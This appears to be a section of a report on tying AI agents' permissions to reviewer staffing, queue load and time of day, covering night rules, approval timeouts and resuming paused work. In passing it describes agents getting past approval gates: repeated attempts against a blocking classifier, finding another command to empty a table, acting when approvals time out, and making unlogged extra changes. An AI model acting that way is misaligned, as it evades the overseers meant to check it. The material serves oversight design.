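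Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy in advance, and to decide which actions need a person's approval, such as those that are irreversible or have serious consequences. It also recommends training overseers and regularly checking that their oversight still works. An organisation could discover through these checks that its night reviewers miss more than its day reviewers, but the framework sets no staffing level, workload limit or rule for nights and weekends.

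### Minimums and sliding scales

The reactor and trading rules set a minimum level of staffing below which the activity must stop. Release freezes and Chaos Monkey's schedule work the same way, except that they rely on the calendar instead of counting the people available. An error budget measures reliability by degrees, but activity still stops completely when the budget is used up. Only the flight reductions adjusted activity by degrees.

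| Practice | What agent deployments share with it | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor crews | A fault may need someone who knows the system at once | A shut-down reactor still needs cooling, while many agents can simply wait |
| Trading supervision | Software can do great damage within minutes | Exchanges have closing times, while an event can wake an agent at any hour |
| Release freezes and Chaos Monkey | Much of the risky work can wait for office hours | A developer can start a new agent at any moment, freeze or not |
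| Error budgets | Recent failures are a warning about future ones | Users notice an outage, but an agent's mistake can stay hidden for weeks |
| Flight reductions | The overseers' load grows with the number of agents running | An operator can pause an agent in seconds, while airlines need days |

The last difference favours agents, because an organisation could adjust the number of agents running to suit each shift, or even each reviewer's queue. It could pause the least important tasks first, as short-staffed air traffic controllers did with practice approaches. This approach suits work where each extra agent adds a little to reviewers' workload and most mistakes can be reversed.

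A minimum suits actions where a single mistake would be very serious, such as changes to a production database. If nobody qualified is on duty, halving the number of such changes still leaves the rest unsupervised. An organisation can use a minimum for its most dangerous actions and a scale for everything else.

Both approaches can create a backlog. If ten agents each leave 12 requests overnight, one reviewer who takes two minutes per request starts the day with four hours of reviewing. The organisation should expect more mistakes that morning, as Google does after a holiday freeze. It could spread the requests over the day or have some agents stop preparing new ones before the queue gets that long.

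## Permissions that change with staffing and load

Capacity-dependent permissions tighten when an agent's overseers have less capacity and loosen when they have more. Few people have proposed such a rule for AI agents in any detail. Several products change an agent's permissions according to the time of day, and a few respond to the length of a queue, but none of the products described below appears to check whether the agent's overseers are available. Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether such rules prevent harm.

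### Two proposals

The most direct proposal is in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote for the Australian government in August 2026. It advises organisations to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period, and to track measures such as queue age, approvals per hour and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the system "must introduce latency, pause low-priority agents, or add reviewers".

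Introducing latency slows the agents down, which spreads their requests over a longer time. Pausing agents stops new requests. Only adding reviewers keeps all the work moving, but it may be impossible at 3 a.m. None of the three remedies lets more actions through without review, as an organisation might otherwise do to clear an overloaded queue.

The Gradient Institute leaves the limit to each organisation but describes a test that could help set it. People first judge a sample of past cases with plenty of time. The organisation then compares their answers with what reviewers catch under a normal workload, and the difference shows how much reviewers miss because of the workload.

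Hsu and colleagues would reclassify an agent from T2, where a person approves every material action, to T3, where the agent asks for help when unsure, if its approvals turn out to be a formality. They don't propose a timetable, but their rule implies that an agent with the same settings could be T2 in the afternoon and T3 after midnight if its reviewers stop reading carefully at night. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) also treats autonomy levels as a description of how people use an agent, so one coding agent can be at different levels on different jobs.

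A T4 agent acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested way of stopping safely may be less dangerous than a T3 agent that depends on an unreliable person. A night rule could therefore allow fewer kinds of action and let the agent take them without asking, instead of requiring more approvals.

### Rules that follow the clock

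*The Quiet-Hours Rule for Autonomous Changes* (2026), an anonymous blog post, makes the plainest case for restricting agents at night. Under its sample policy, between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. an agent may not publish anything externally or extend a new release to more users, and it needs a person's approval to write to internal systems. Blocked work waits in a queue until morning. The post justifies these limits on the grounds that agents are harder to supervise at night, not that they perform worse. It offers no results, but its argument fits the evidence on reduced staffing and tiredness.

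SafeClaw, a small vendor's tool for controlling agents, already lets companies vary an agent's permissions by time and day. Authensor's *Time-Based Policies* gives an example in which standard rules apply from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays and strict rules apply at other times. When the agent needs a decision out of hours, it pauses until people are back at work. A company can also forbid deployments at night, or cut the agent's budget from $50 a day to $5 at weekends.

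Waxell's *Time-of-Day Gating Policy* blocks an agent's runs outside set hours, and its documentation describes how the rule can fail unnoticed. By default, the software checks the time only when a run starts, so a run that begins at 5:55 p.m. can continue past a 6 p.m. limit. An empty list of hours means no restriction. If someone mistypes the time zone, the software uses UTC, so in winter an agent meant to work from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Chicago would work from 3 a.m. to noon.

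OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, can also confine a scheduled job to certain hours, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*.

A clock is easy to use and hard for an agent to influence, but it gives only a rough idea of who is at work. A rule based on weekday office hours would have counted Citigroup as fully staffed on the morning of the public holiday when its usual monitoring desk was away.

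### Rules that follow a queue or a rota

*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes Hive, a system that runs a group of agents on software projects. Every five minutes, Hive counts the open issues and proposed code changes, then chooses one of four modes. If more than 20 items are waiting, it pauses the agents that work on architecture and outreach, and every ten minutes it runs the agents that scan for problems and review code. Hive switches modes automatically, using thresholds that people set.

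Hive's approach is close to the Gradient Institute's idea of pausing low-priority agents, but Hive measures a backlog of work for agents, and its reviewer is also an agent. Running the scanner more often during a surge might even give human reviewers more to read.

Capping unfinished work can tie the pace of new work to reviewers' capacity without measuring that capacity. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains how project maintainers can limit the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) an outside contributor has open at once. Requests from the contributor's AI agents count towards the limit. Developers now merge more than 90 million pull requests a month on GitHub, up from about 25 million in January 2023, but a person still takes about as long to review one.

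If a contributor can have three requests open at once and each stays open for a day, they can submit about three a day. If the maintainers take a week off, the contributor has to stop after three, and nobody has to update a rota. But the limit applies to each contributor separately, so with 100 contributors, 300 requests could still be waiting when the maintainers return.

GitHub offers a similar control for agents that run automatically. Before each run, the software can search for open items, such as pull requests with a certain label, and skip the run if it finds a set number of them. A company could use this to stop an agent from preparing new changes while ten of its earlier ones still need review.

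Companies also tie people's permissions to the on-call rota. PagerDuty, which makes paging software, works with the access-control product Opal to give engineers powerful permissions while they are on call and remove them afterwards. Teleport can automatically approve an access request if the person who made it is on call. Opal also gives AI agents temporary permissions. But these products check whether the person who wants access is on call, and a rule for agents would have to check the overseer instead. Authensor is still exploring a link between its scheduler and people's calendars and on-call rotas.

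The large cloud companies classify actions without regard to staffing. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers: the agent acts alone, acts and notifies someone, or waits for approval. The tier depends on the action's impact and on whether people can reverse it. AWS also advises companies to monitor the length of the approval queue, but a long queue doesn't move an action to a different tier. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Customers can choose whether it needs approval or acts autonomously for each trigger and each scheduled task. By default, at any time of day, it needs approval to respond to an incident but not to carry out a scheduled task.

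### Building a rule

An organisation could base the agent's permissions on the number of people on duty, the age of the oldest open request, and the time those people need to intervene. It should count only people who are qualified to judge the agent's work and have recently confirmed that they are available. It can use drills to measure the time they need to intervene.

The agent must not be able to change the staffing and load data that determine its permissions. In an example from Microsoft, an alert arrives at 3:47 a.m. while the engineer is asleep, and the agent acknowledges it. If staffing were measured by how quickly alerts are acknowledged, the middle of the night would then appear to be the best-staffed part of the day.

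Permissions should also depend on how much oversight the work needs. Azevedo's formula gives the longest time each step of a workflow should run before a person checks it. Suppose a company runs 40 steps, each of which needs a ten-minute check every five hours. Those checks take 80 minutes of reviewer time per hour. One reviewer at 70% utilisation has 42 minutes, enough for 21 steps, so the other 19 should pause until a second reviewer arrives.

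Next, the organisation needs to sort the agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Hsu and colleagues list twelve classes of action, from reading data to creating other agents. They rate internal notes as reversible, messages to customers as hard to reverse, and payments as irreversible.

Staffing can change whether an action is classed as reversible. If a firm has 30 minutes to cancel a trade, the trade is reversible when someone would notice a mistake and cancel within ten minutes. It is irreversible in practice when the only overseer is asleep and needs 45 minutes to respond. The rule should therefore compare the time an overseer needs to intervene with the time left to undo the action, as *SARC* does with waits for review.

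The organisation then needs thresholds for switching between modes. For example, overload mode could begin once the oldest request has waited 15 minutes and end only after the longest wait has stayed below five minutes for half an hour. Without this delay, permissions would keep switching back and forth, because the longest wait drops each time a reviewer answers the oldest request and then climbs again. GitLab uses the same pattern to protect a database from background jobs. According to GitLab's *Sidekiq Concurrency Limit*, every minute while the problem lasts, the software lowers the limit on simultaneous jobs, down to one if necessary, and it restores the limit much more slowly.

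Overload mode should not send people more requests. Take the earlier example of eight agents that make 24 requests an hour to a reviewer who can answer 30. If a burst triggers overload mode, and overload mode doubles the escalation rate, the reviewer gets 48 requests an hour and the backlog grows by 18 an hour. If it pauses four of the agents instead, the reviewer gets only 12 and the backlog shrinks by 18 an hour.

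The table applies these ideas to an invented agent that maintains the software of an online shop.

| Action | Day: two reviewers on duty | Night: one engineer on call | Overload: oldest request over 15 minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs, run tests, draft a fix | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead for urgent jobs, while other jobs pause |
| Restart a server, with a tested way to recover | Goes ahead and notifies a reviewer | Goes ahead, at most twice an hour, and a person checks in the morning | Goes ahead, at most twice an hour |
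| Merge code into the main version | Waits for approval | Waits until morning | Waits for approval, and the agent submits no more changes |
| Email customers | Waits for approval | Saves a draft | Saves a draft |
| Alter the production database | Waits for approval | Waits until morning, or pages the engineer if the shop is down | Waits until the queue recovers, unless the shop is down |
| Change its own permissions | Never | Never | Never |

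If the staffing data is missing or out of date, the harness should apply the strictest column. SafeClaw does something similar when no part of its schedule matches the current time.

### When waiting is worth the delay

A simple calculation shows when a schedule is useful. Suppose an action is harmful once in 1,000 times and each harmful case costs $50,000. Let *q* be the chance that a person stops a harmful action in time. The expected loss from one action is then

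*(1/1,000) × $50,000 × (1 − q) = $50 × (1 − q)*

If *q* is 0.8 by day and 0.1 at night, the expected loss from acting is $10 by day and $45 at night. If holding the action costs $20 in lost time, acting is better by day and waiting is better at night.

Waiting does not remove the whole $45, however, because the agent will still take the action the next morning, with an expected loss of $10. The full cost of waiting is therefore $30, which is still less than $45. In general, if *p* is the chance of harm, *L* the loss and *h* the holding cost, an action should wait for the day when

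*p × L × (q by day − q at night) > h*

The difference between the two values of *q* is what matters. The second row of this table uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers for the day and their approximate rate after 50 or more prompts as a stand-in for the night.

| Chance that a person stops a harmful action | Expected loss by day | Expected loss at night | Saved by waiting for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
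| 80% by day, 10% at night | $10 | $45 | $35 |
| 13.6% by day, 5% at night | $43 | $48 | about $4 |

With reviewers like those testers, the schedule hardly matters. Waiting would cost $20 and save about $4, so the organisation would do better to improve its daytime reviews, find another safeguard, or forbid the action. A delay can still be worthwhile with poor reviewers if enough is at stake. If each harmful case cost $5 million instead of $50,000, waiting would save about $430.

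If the repair is urgent, the night answer in the first row changes from waiting to acting. Suppose holding the repair until morning costs $500 because the shop can't take orders. Acting at night then has an expected loss of $45, compared with $510 for waiting. Waiting is better only if the repair is harmful more than about once in 70 times.

Held actions also make the morning busier. If the extra requests lowered the daytime *q* from 0.8 to 0.5, waiting would save only $20, the same amount it costs. An organisation should therefore measure its daytime catch rate on mornings with a backlog as well as on quiet afternoons.

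### Should overload give the machine more to do?

Research on adaptive automation, in which software takes over part of an overloaded person's work and returns it later, seems to support the opposite rule. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009). Participants supervised simulated air and ground vehicles while watching for changes on a display. In one condition, software began to identify targets for them only when they were missing too many changes. They noticed more changes and had a lower workload than participants without the software, and the benefits were greater than when the software ran all the time.

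Queueing theory can lead to a similar conclusion. In the model in *Queue & AI*, a reviewer with scarce attention does best to check only riskier drafts and let more low-risk and medium-risk ones through. *The Human Review Queue Is Your P0 SLA* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends sending fewer items to people. It describes a common policy in which the system automatically approves an item if it is more than about 90% confident, rejects it below 70%, and sends the rest to a person.

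These approaches make sense for mistakes that someone can repair. In *Queue & AI*, a missed mistake comes back as more work, but more work can't undo the leak of a customer list. The adaptive software in the 2009 experiment also took over a recognition task from the operator; it did not approve its own risky actions, as an agent with looser permissions would. An overloaded reviewer might benefit in the same way from software that groups similar requests or finds the relevant lines of code.

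An organisation can also pause most agents for an hour, which is not an option with an aircraft in flight.

Adaptive automation research suggests giving reviewers some of the machine's work when they have too little to do. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people supervise software that watched simulated engine gauges. Participants caught more of the software's later failures after a short period of watching the gauges themselves. These experiments were short simulations, so they don't show how well the method would work over months of reviewing agents. The Gradient Institute also recommends reserving some decisions for people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills.

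### Faults that cannot wait until morning

Strict night rules could prevent an agent from repairing a fault when people are slowest to respond. Microsoft advertises its Azure agent for such repairs. *Stop Running Runbooks at 3 am* (dchelupati, 2025), a company blog post, describes following repair instructions by hand at that hour as tedious and error-prone.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out conditions for giving agents more autonomy when human review is too slow. An accountable person defines an "action envelope" in advance, a set of actions the agent may take immediately and the limits on them. People must be able to undo any action in the envelope quickly enough for the organisation to tolerate a mistake. They audit a sample of these actions afterwards and can stop the agent at any time. Actions outside the envelope need approval, and the agent may not take them if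 there is no time to get it.

Ghanem judges each action by five criteria: how much harm it could do, whether people can reverse it, how urgent it is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence it. Urgency depends on the time available compared with the time a competent person needs to review the action, so staffing can change whether the agent may act alone. Suppose a hacked server is leaking data and someone must disconnect it within ten minutes. By day, a reviewer answers in five minutes, so the agent can ask. At night, the engineer needs 25 minutes, so either the agent disconnects the server or the leak continues. Ghanem would allow the agent to act if the company has tested an automatic way to restore the server.

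For an action like this, permissions should loosen at night. The night column in the table above already allows restarts and could also allow disconnecting a server. Ghanem insists that a person make any change to an envelope, but a schedule can meet this condition if the same person approves the day and night envelopes in advance and the software only switches between them.

There is good evidence that software can do some security work without people. Ghanem cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition that prohibited human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted fixes for 68% of those. But the competition did not test repairs to a live service.

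Evidence on repairs to live services is scarcer. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes. Researchers had tested one of those two in a user study and the other on test systems, but neither in a controlled comparison on a live service. The survey excluded claims that appeared only in marketing, so commercial products may be further ahead than it suggests.

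Ghanem also argues that auditing a sample of actions inside a well-designed envelope catches more than approving every action at high volume. That is plausible, given how many dangerous commands people approve, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* does not compare the two directly. An audit also depends on what the agent records. In the TechRadar opinion piece *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, Markus Nispel of the networking company Extreme Networks imagines an agent that fixes a fault at 4 a.m. and makes three other changes along the way. The logs don't flag them, so the person who checks in the morning assumes all is well. The envelope for night work should therefore name the exact repair allowed, and the harness should block everything else.

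### Losing track of the mode

People can forget which mode a machine is in and expect it to behave as it would in another. Researchers call this mode confusion, and much of the evidence comes from aviation. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The pilots had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, so the same digits set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, which was far too steep.

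Experienced pilots miss mode changes in simulators too. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) reports an eye-tracking study of 20 airline pilots on a simulated Boeing 747 flight. The pilots watched speed, height and direction closely, but often failed to check the display that showed the autopilot's mode or to notice when the mode changed by itself.

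Reviewers could make similar mistakes with an agent. A developer who leaves at 7 p.m. might assume the strict rules have started, even though overtime has kept the day rules in force. The three modes and six types of action in the table above already make 18 combinations, so an organisation should use few modes and show the current one on every request.

It should also notify users both when rules tighten and when they loosen. SafeClaw notifies the user when stricter rules take effect, but its documentation describes only a log entry when rules loosen. Missing that change may be more dangerous, because a user who still expects the agent to ask for permission has less reason to watch it.

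A change of mode can also leave work half finished. SafeClaw lets the current action finish under the old rules and applies the new rules to the next one. This works for a single edit, but a database change may need ten actions, and stopping after the sixth could be worse than finishing or never starting. If the night rules begin at 6 p.m., the harness could block a two-hour change from starting after 4 p.m.

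### Approving quickly to restore autonomy

If a long queue restricts the agent, managers and reviewers have a reason to clear it as fast as possible. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each of 30 requests finishes in an hour, while one who approves each in five seconds without reading it finishes in two and a half minutes. A rule based only on queue age would start loosening the agent's restrictions almost an hour earlier in the second case.

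Evidence from patent offices suggests that people become more lenient when they have less time. Patent examiners get fewer hours for each application as they are promoted. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research which found that after these promotions, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. Examiners weren't overseeing agents, so the research shows the effect of time pressure but not of an incentive to release an agent.

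Software developers describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes one developer as saying that because people have to work so fast, "things are getting pushed that aren't ready". The paper's survey was inconclusive on whether the pressure lets changes through without the review that developers want, though 56% of respondents agreed that reviewing had affected their fatigue.

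An organisation can weaken this incentive by making the return to looser permissions depend on the quality of reviews as well as their speed. The harness could ignore any approval that came faster than a person could read the request, and keep the strict rules until reviewers had caught enough of the errors recently planted to test them. The second check would have to cover several weeks to include enough planted errors. The manager whose project is waiting should not set the thresholds.

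*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person and can search for an answer while they wait. An agent that finds the answer before the person replies can withdraw its question from the queue. Withdrawal suits requests for information, but an agent should not be able to withdraw a request for permission and then act anyway.

### Actions that are dangerous at any hour

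Some actions that are too dangerous for an agent at 3 a.m. are also too dangerous at noon. No level of staffing would justify letting an agent turn off its own logs or widen its own permissions, so the harness should always block both.

For other actions, the time of day affects how much damage a mistake does, even if the agent is equally likely to make one at any hour. A faulty price change may affect a few orders if someone corrects it in five minutes, while the same change at midnight could affect every order until morning.

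The objection is more persuasive when the benefit of a schedule is small. In the first row of the expected-loss table, waiting costs $30 instead of $45 for each night-time action, so a company with 50 such actions a week would save $750 a week. If confusion over modes led to one extra $50,000 mistake every 15 months or so, the saving would disappear. With reviewers as weak as those in the second row, a schedule would save nothing, and one fixed rule for the whole week would be cheaper and easier to understand.

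## What an agent does when nobody answers

An agent that asks for approval at night may get no reply, so its harness needs a rule for silence.

### Six responses to an unanswered request

| Response | What can go wrong | Actions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | The problem gets worse, or other work stalls | Actions with no deadline, such as merging code |
| Refuse and stop | The job stays undone or half done | Optional actions, and jobs that have reached a safe stopping point |
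| Proceed after a deadline | A mistake goes ahead without review | Minor actions that someone can easily reverse |
| Ask someone else | The second person may not know enough to judge, or may wake up for something trivial | Urgent actions that could do serious damage |
| Do other work | The new work may depend on the missing answer, and may produce more requests | Jobs with several independent parts |
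| Take a reversible step | The step may hide the problem or have side effects | Problems that will become serious before a reviewer returns |

If an agent may proceed once a deadline passes without an answer, the approval requirement only delays it. The human is then on the loop rather than in the loop, with, say, five minutes to object, which gives no protection if that person is asleep.

Asking someone else works best when one named person has the job of answering. If the request goes to a whole team, each member may assume a colleague will answer.

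An agent loses less time if it does other work while it waits for an answer. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent receives an estimated waiting time, then moves on to other tasks or plans alternatives. Those alternatives need limits, because an agent that cannot get approval to delete a table might find another command that empties it.

### What current products do

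HiveMQ, whose software connects industrial machines, lets customers choose what its agents do when a request for approval expires. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the agent can carry out the action as if a person had approved it, skip it for the current cycle, or cancel it. By default, the agent waits five minutes and then carries out the action. HiveMQ recommends cancelling instead for high-impact actions, such as deleting records.

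For agents that run overnight, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call, running the agent only in staffed hours, or setting a short timeout after which it continues without approval. It advises using the timeout only for actions that "tolerate an unapproved run". If an organisation accepts unapproved runs of an action, it would do better to list that action as needing no approval, so that nobody mistakes the timeout for a safeguard.

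Claude Code's response to repeated blocks depends on whether a user is present. If one is, auto mode pauses to ask her and resumes once she approves the prompted action. If a script is running the agent and there is nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working, according to Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its account of building auto mode that an earlier version ended the run at that point.

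An agent that carries on after a block can still finish the rest of a long job if the block was a mistake, but carrying on also gives a misguided agent more attempts. Suppose a classifier stops 89% of dangerous commands, as auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment, and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one gets through would be 30% over three attempts and 69% over ten. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a classifier will often judge similar commands alike. Even so, a limit on attempts is useful when nobody is watching.

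Claude Code can also ask its user a multiple-choice question. The blog post *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* explains that users can set a time limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes, or choose no limit. According to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, when the time runs out, the agent continues with whichever option is selected on the screen. The user may not have meant to choose that option.

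Sometimes the software reports silence to the agent as an answer. The code editor Cursor confirmed such a bug in a thread on its user forum, *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. When an idle connection dropped, the editor could abandon a pending question and tell the agent that the user had skipped it. That message gives the agent a reason to proceed, even though it has reason to wait if nobody saw the question. HiveMQ's option to cancel on timeout records a refusal, which could make an absent reviewer look like a strict one. Logs should record silence separately from decisions.

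Other software keeps waiting for an answer. According to Anthropic's *處理批准和使用者輸入*, a request in the company's toolkit for building agents can stay open indefinitely, and the program can shut down and resume from a saved session when the answer arrives. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a harness for personal agents that also pauses the work until a person replies.

### Planning who decides, and when

A fixed timeout treats every request alike. Adjustable autonomy, in which a system changes how much it decides for itself, is more flexible. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe developed one such approach after simpler rules had failed in their own office (*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2011; first published in 2002).

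A research group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves, in which each person had a software agent that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch. An early version of the agent learned from examples when to ask its user. If the user didn't reply, the agent waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room without an update.

The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided alone. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. An agent also postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because it planned only one step ahead.

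Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a planned sequence of transfers of control. An agent might ask its user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and finally decide for itself. Postponing the meeting inconveniences the other people attending but buys time for a reply. In simple form, the value of asking one person and waiting for the answer is

*Expected utility = sum over all times t of P(reply at t) × (Q − W(t))*

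*Q* is the expected quality of the person's decision, which takes account of possible mistakes and the harm they would do. *W(t)* is the cost of having waited until time *t*. If the agent takes the decision back at time *T*, the sum stops at *T* and gains one more term:

*P(no reply by T) × (Q of the agent's own decision − W(T))*

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 points, the agent's is worth 4, and asking with a five-minute limit subtracts 1 point for the delay, whether or not the user replies. If the chance of a reply is 60%, asking is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6 points, which is better than the 4 points from deciding at once. If the chance is only 10%, asking is worth 3.6 points, so the agent should decide at once.

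If the agent might cancel an important meeting by mistake, its decision could instead be worth −20. With a 60% chance of a reply, the same five-minute limit is then worth −3. If the agent can postpone the meeting, losing another 2 points but raising the chance of a reply to 95%, the value rises to 5.5. A fixed timeout therefore works tolerably only when the agent decides nearly as well as the person.

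Under the model, an agent should also stop waiting when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of a better decision. If harm from delay grows at a steady rate and a reply stays equally likely, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, however much time has passed. To justify acting without a reply, it needs a sign that delay is becoming more harmful or that a reply is becoming less likely, for example because the reviewer has gone home.

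Postponing a deadline helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, Scerri and colleagues calculated a value of 14.6 whether the agent decided alone or asked first. Adding a postponement cut this to 7.7, because the delay would have disrupted everyone's plans and probably would not have produced an answer.

Ten people used the improved system heavily from June to December 2000. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings and never repeated the earlier serious mistakes. They usually made at least half of the changes to meeting times on their own. But the trial had no comparison group, and a badly timed meeting does much less harm than a lost database.

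The approach also conflicts with tighter permissions at night. As a prompt reply becomes less likely, these agents ask less and decide more themselves, so they could have the most freedom at 3 a.m. An accurate formula would still stop them from taking a very dangerous action, because it would give their own decision a large negative value. But an overconfident agent would overestimate that value. An organisation should set the values itself and forbid some actions whatever the formula recommends. Scerri and colleagues included such prohibitions, which some users applied to stop their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime.

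### A disk that will be full at 5 a.m.

At 2 a.m., an agent that maintains an online shop's database finds that the disk will be full at 5 a.m., which would stop the shop from taking orders. The agent proposes deleting old records, but that needs approval, and the reviewer won't be back until 8 a.m.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an outage costs $2,000 an hour. The deletion has a 5% chance of destroying records the company still needs, at a loss of $200,000, and the reviewer would catch such a mistake 80% of the time. Temporary storage costs $50 and has a 2% chance of failing, in which case the outage happens anyway.

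| Response | Expected outage cost | Expected loss from a bad deletion | Storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until 8 a.m. | $6,000 | $2,000 | – | $8,000 |
| Delete without approval | – | $10,000 | – | $10,000 |
| Add storage and wait for the reviewer | $120 | $2,000 | $50 | $2,170 |

Waiting causes a three-hour outage, even though it looks cautious. Without extra storage, deleting records would be better than waiting only if a bad deletion cost less than $150,000. Adding storage is better than either because the shop urgently needs space, and the decision about which records to delete can wait.

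The agent also has to choose how much storage to add. If the database grows by 10 GB an hour and has 30 GB free at 2 a.m., adding 30 GB would give it enough space until 8 a.m., when the reviewer may have many other requests. Adding 70 GB would give it enough until noon. A single large extension also avoids a series of small ones, like those made by the agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times.

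If the company has an engineer on call, the agent could page her at 2 a.m. and add the storage at 3 a.m. if she hasn't replied. That leaves two hours to try something else if the storage fails or the disk fills faster than forecast. The agent never takes over the decision to delete.

Even adding disk space needs limits. Amazon's cloud customers can enlarge a disk but not shrink it, so adding a separate temporary disk is easier to undo. If a faulty program is filling the disk with junk, more space only postpones the failure. The company could give advance approval for the agent to add space at most once a night, up to a fixed size, and have it report the change in the morning.

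### When stopping is dangerous

Self-driving car engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not continue its trip. Under a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, a car that signals its driver to take over and gets no response must stop itself, normally after waiting at least ten seconds.

The safest way to stop depends on the situation. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying still can also cause trouble, as it did when Waymo's cars waited in the street for answers during the city's power cut.

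For a software agent, refusing an action can be the dangerous choice. One of HiveMQ's sample agents asks for approval to make an emergency stop on a production line that has failed its quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent cancels the stop and the line keeps running. An agent that halts after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database may leave neither copy complete.

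An organisation should therefore decide in advance where each long job can safely stop. The customer records job, for example, could stop at the end of a batch or after the old database has been restored from a backup. The harness could hold the agent at each stopping point until it has every approval it needs to reach the next one.

The software must also be able to stop the action. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found that an action in an agent framework could finish after the framework had reported a timeout.

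### Resuming after a long pause

When an approval arrives at 8 a.m., the agent has to resume work it stopped hours earlier. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents, handle this correctly.

The CrewAI framework failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, even though it had saved the approvals. The failures occurred where a workflow branches or its branches rejoin. CrewAI did block all 672 refused actions. Google's Agent Development Kit ran only one of two parallel actions when it received the reviewer's approvals together, but ran both when it received them separately. A reviewer who approves a batch of requests in the morning could therefore overestimate how much work has restarted.

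Approvals can also go out of date. In tests of the framework Agno, a reviewer approved a bank transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve. Another payment then broke that condition, but Agno still made the transfer in all four cases with each model. Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to reveal faults, so these figures do not measure how often the faults occur in ordinary use. In smaller tests, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK showed no comparable loss of approved work.

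One remedy is to check an action again after its approval. In the *Faramesh* (2026) design, the software re-evaluates an approved action before it can run, using the current state of the system and the new approval. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to the evidence the reviewer saw and the exact version of the work. A separate program, which alone holds the credentials for the irreversible action, compares these records just before acting. If they don't match, it blocks the action and can send it back for a new review.

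Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design on records of past work, not in a live system. Strict matching could also create more approval requests, because when work changes every hour, an approval may become invalid before the agent can use it.

### The morning backlog

The harness should list first the overnight requests where a delay would soon do serious harm. If it lists them in order of arrival, the 2 a.m. request for the database deletion may appear below a dozen trivial ones from the evening before. Each request should show when the agent made it, what has changed since, which temporary steps the agent took and when they expire. For the database, the reviewer needs to know that the extra storage lasts until noon.

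The harness should also remove requests that no longer matter and merge duplicates. HiveMQ warns that requests pile up if an agent's timeout is longer than the interval between its runs. An agent that runs every five minutes and asks the same question each time would leave 72 copies between 2 a.m. and 8 a.m. A reviewer can settle all 72 with one answer, but an "approve all" button for 72 different requests would encourage the reviewer to approve them without reading them.

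A large backlog can overload the reviewer for days. Suppose 120 requests are waiting at 8 a.m. and 15 more arrive each hour. A reviewer who answers 30 an hour needs eight hours to catch up. If she keeps to the 70% limit, she answers 21 an hour, which leaves six an hour for the backlog, or 48 in an eight-hour day. If another 120 requests arrive each night, the backlog grows by 72 a day. To prevent this, ten agents would each have to leave fewer than five requests a night.

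She may also become less careful as she works through the list. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more prompts, and 70 of these 120 requests come after the fiftieth. This is another reason to put the most dangerous requests first.

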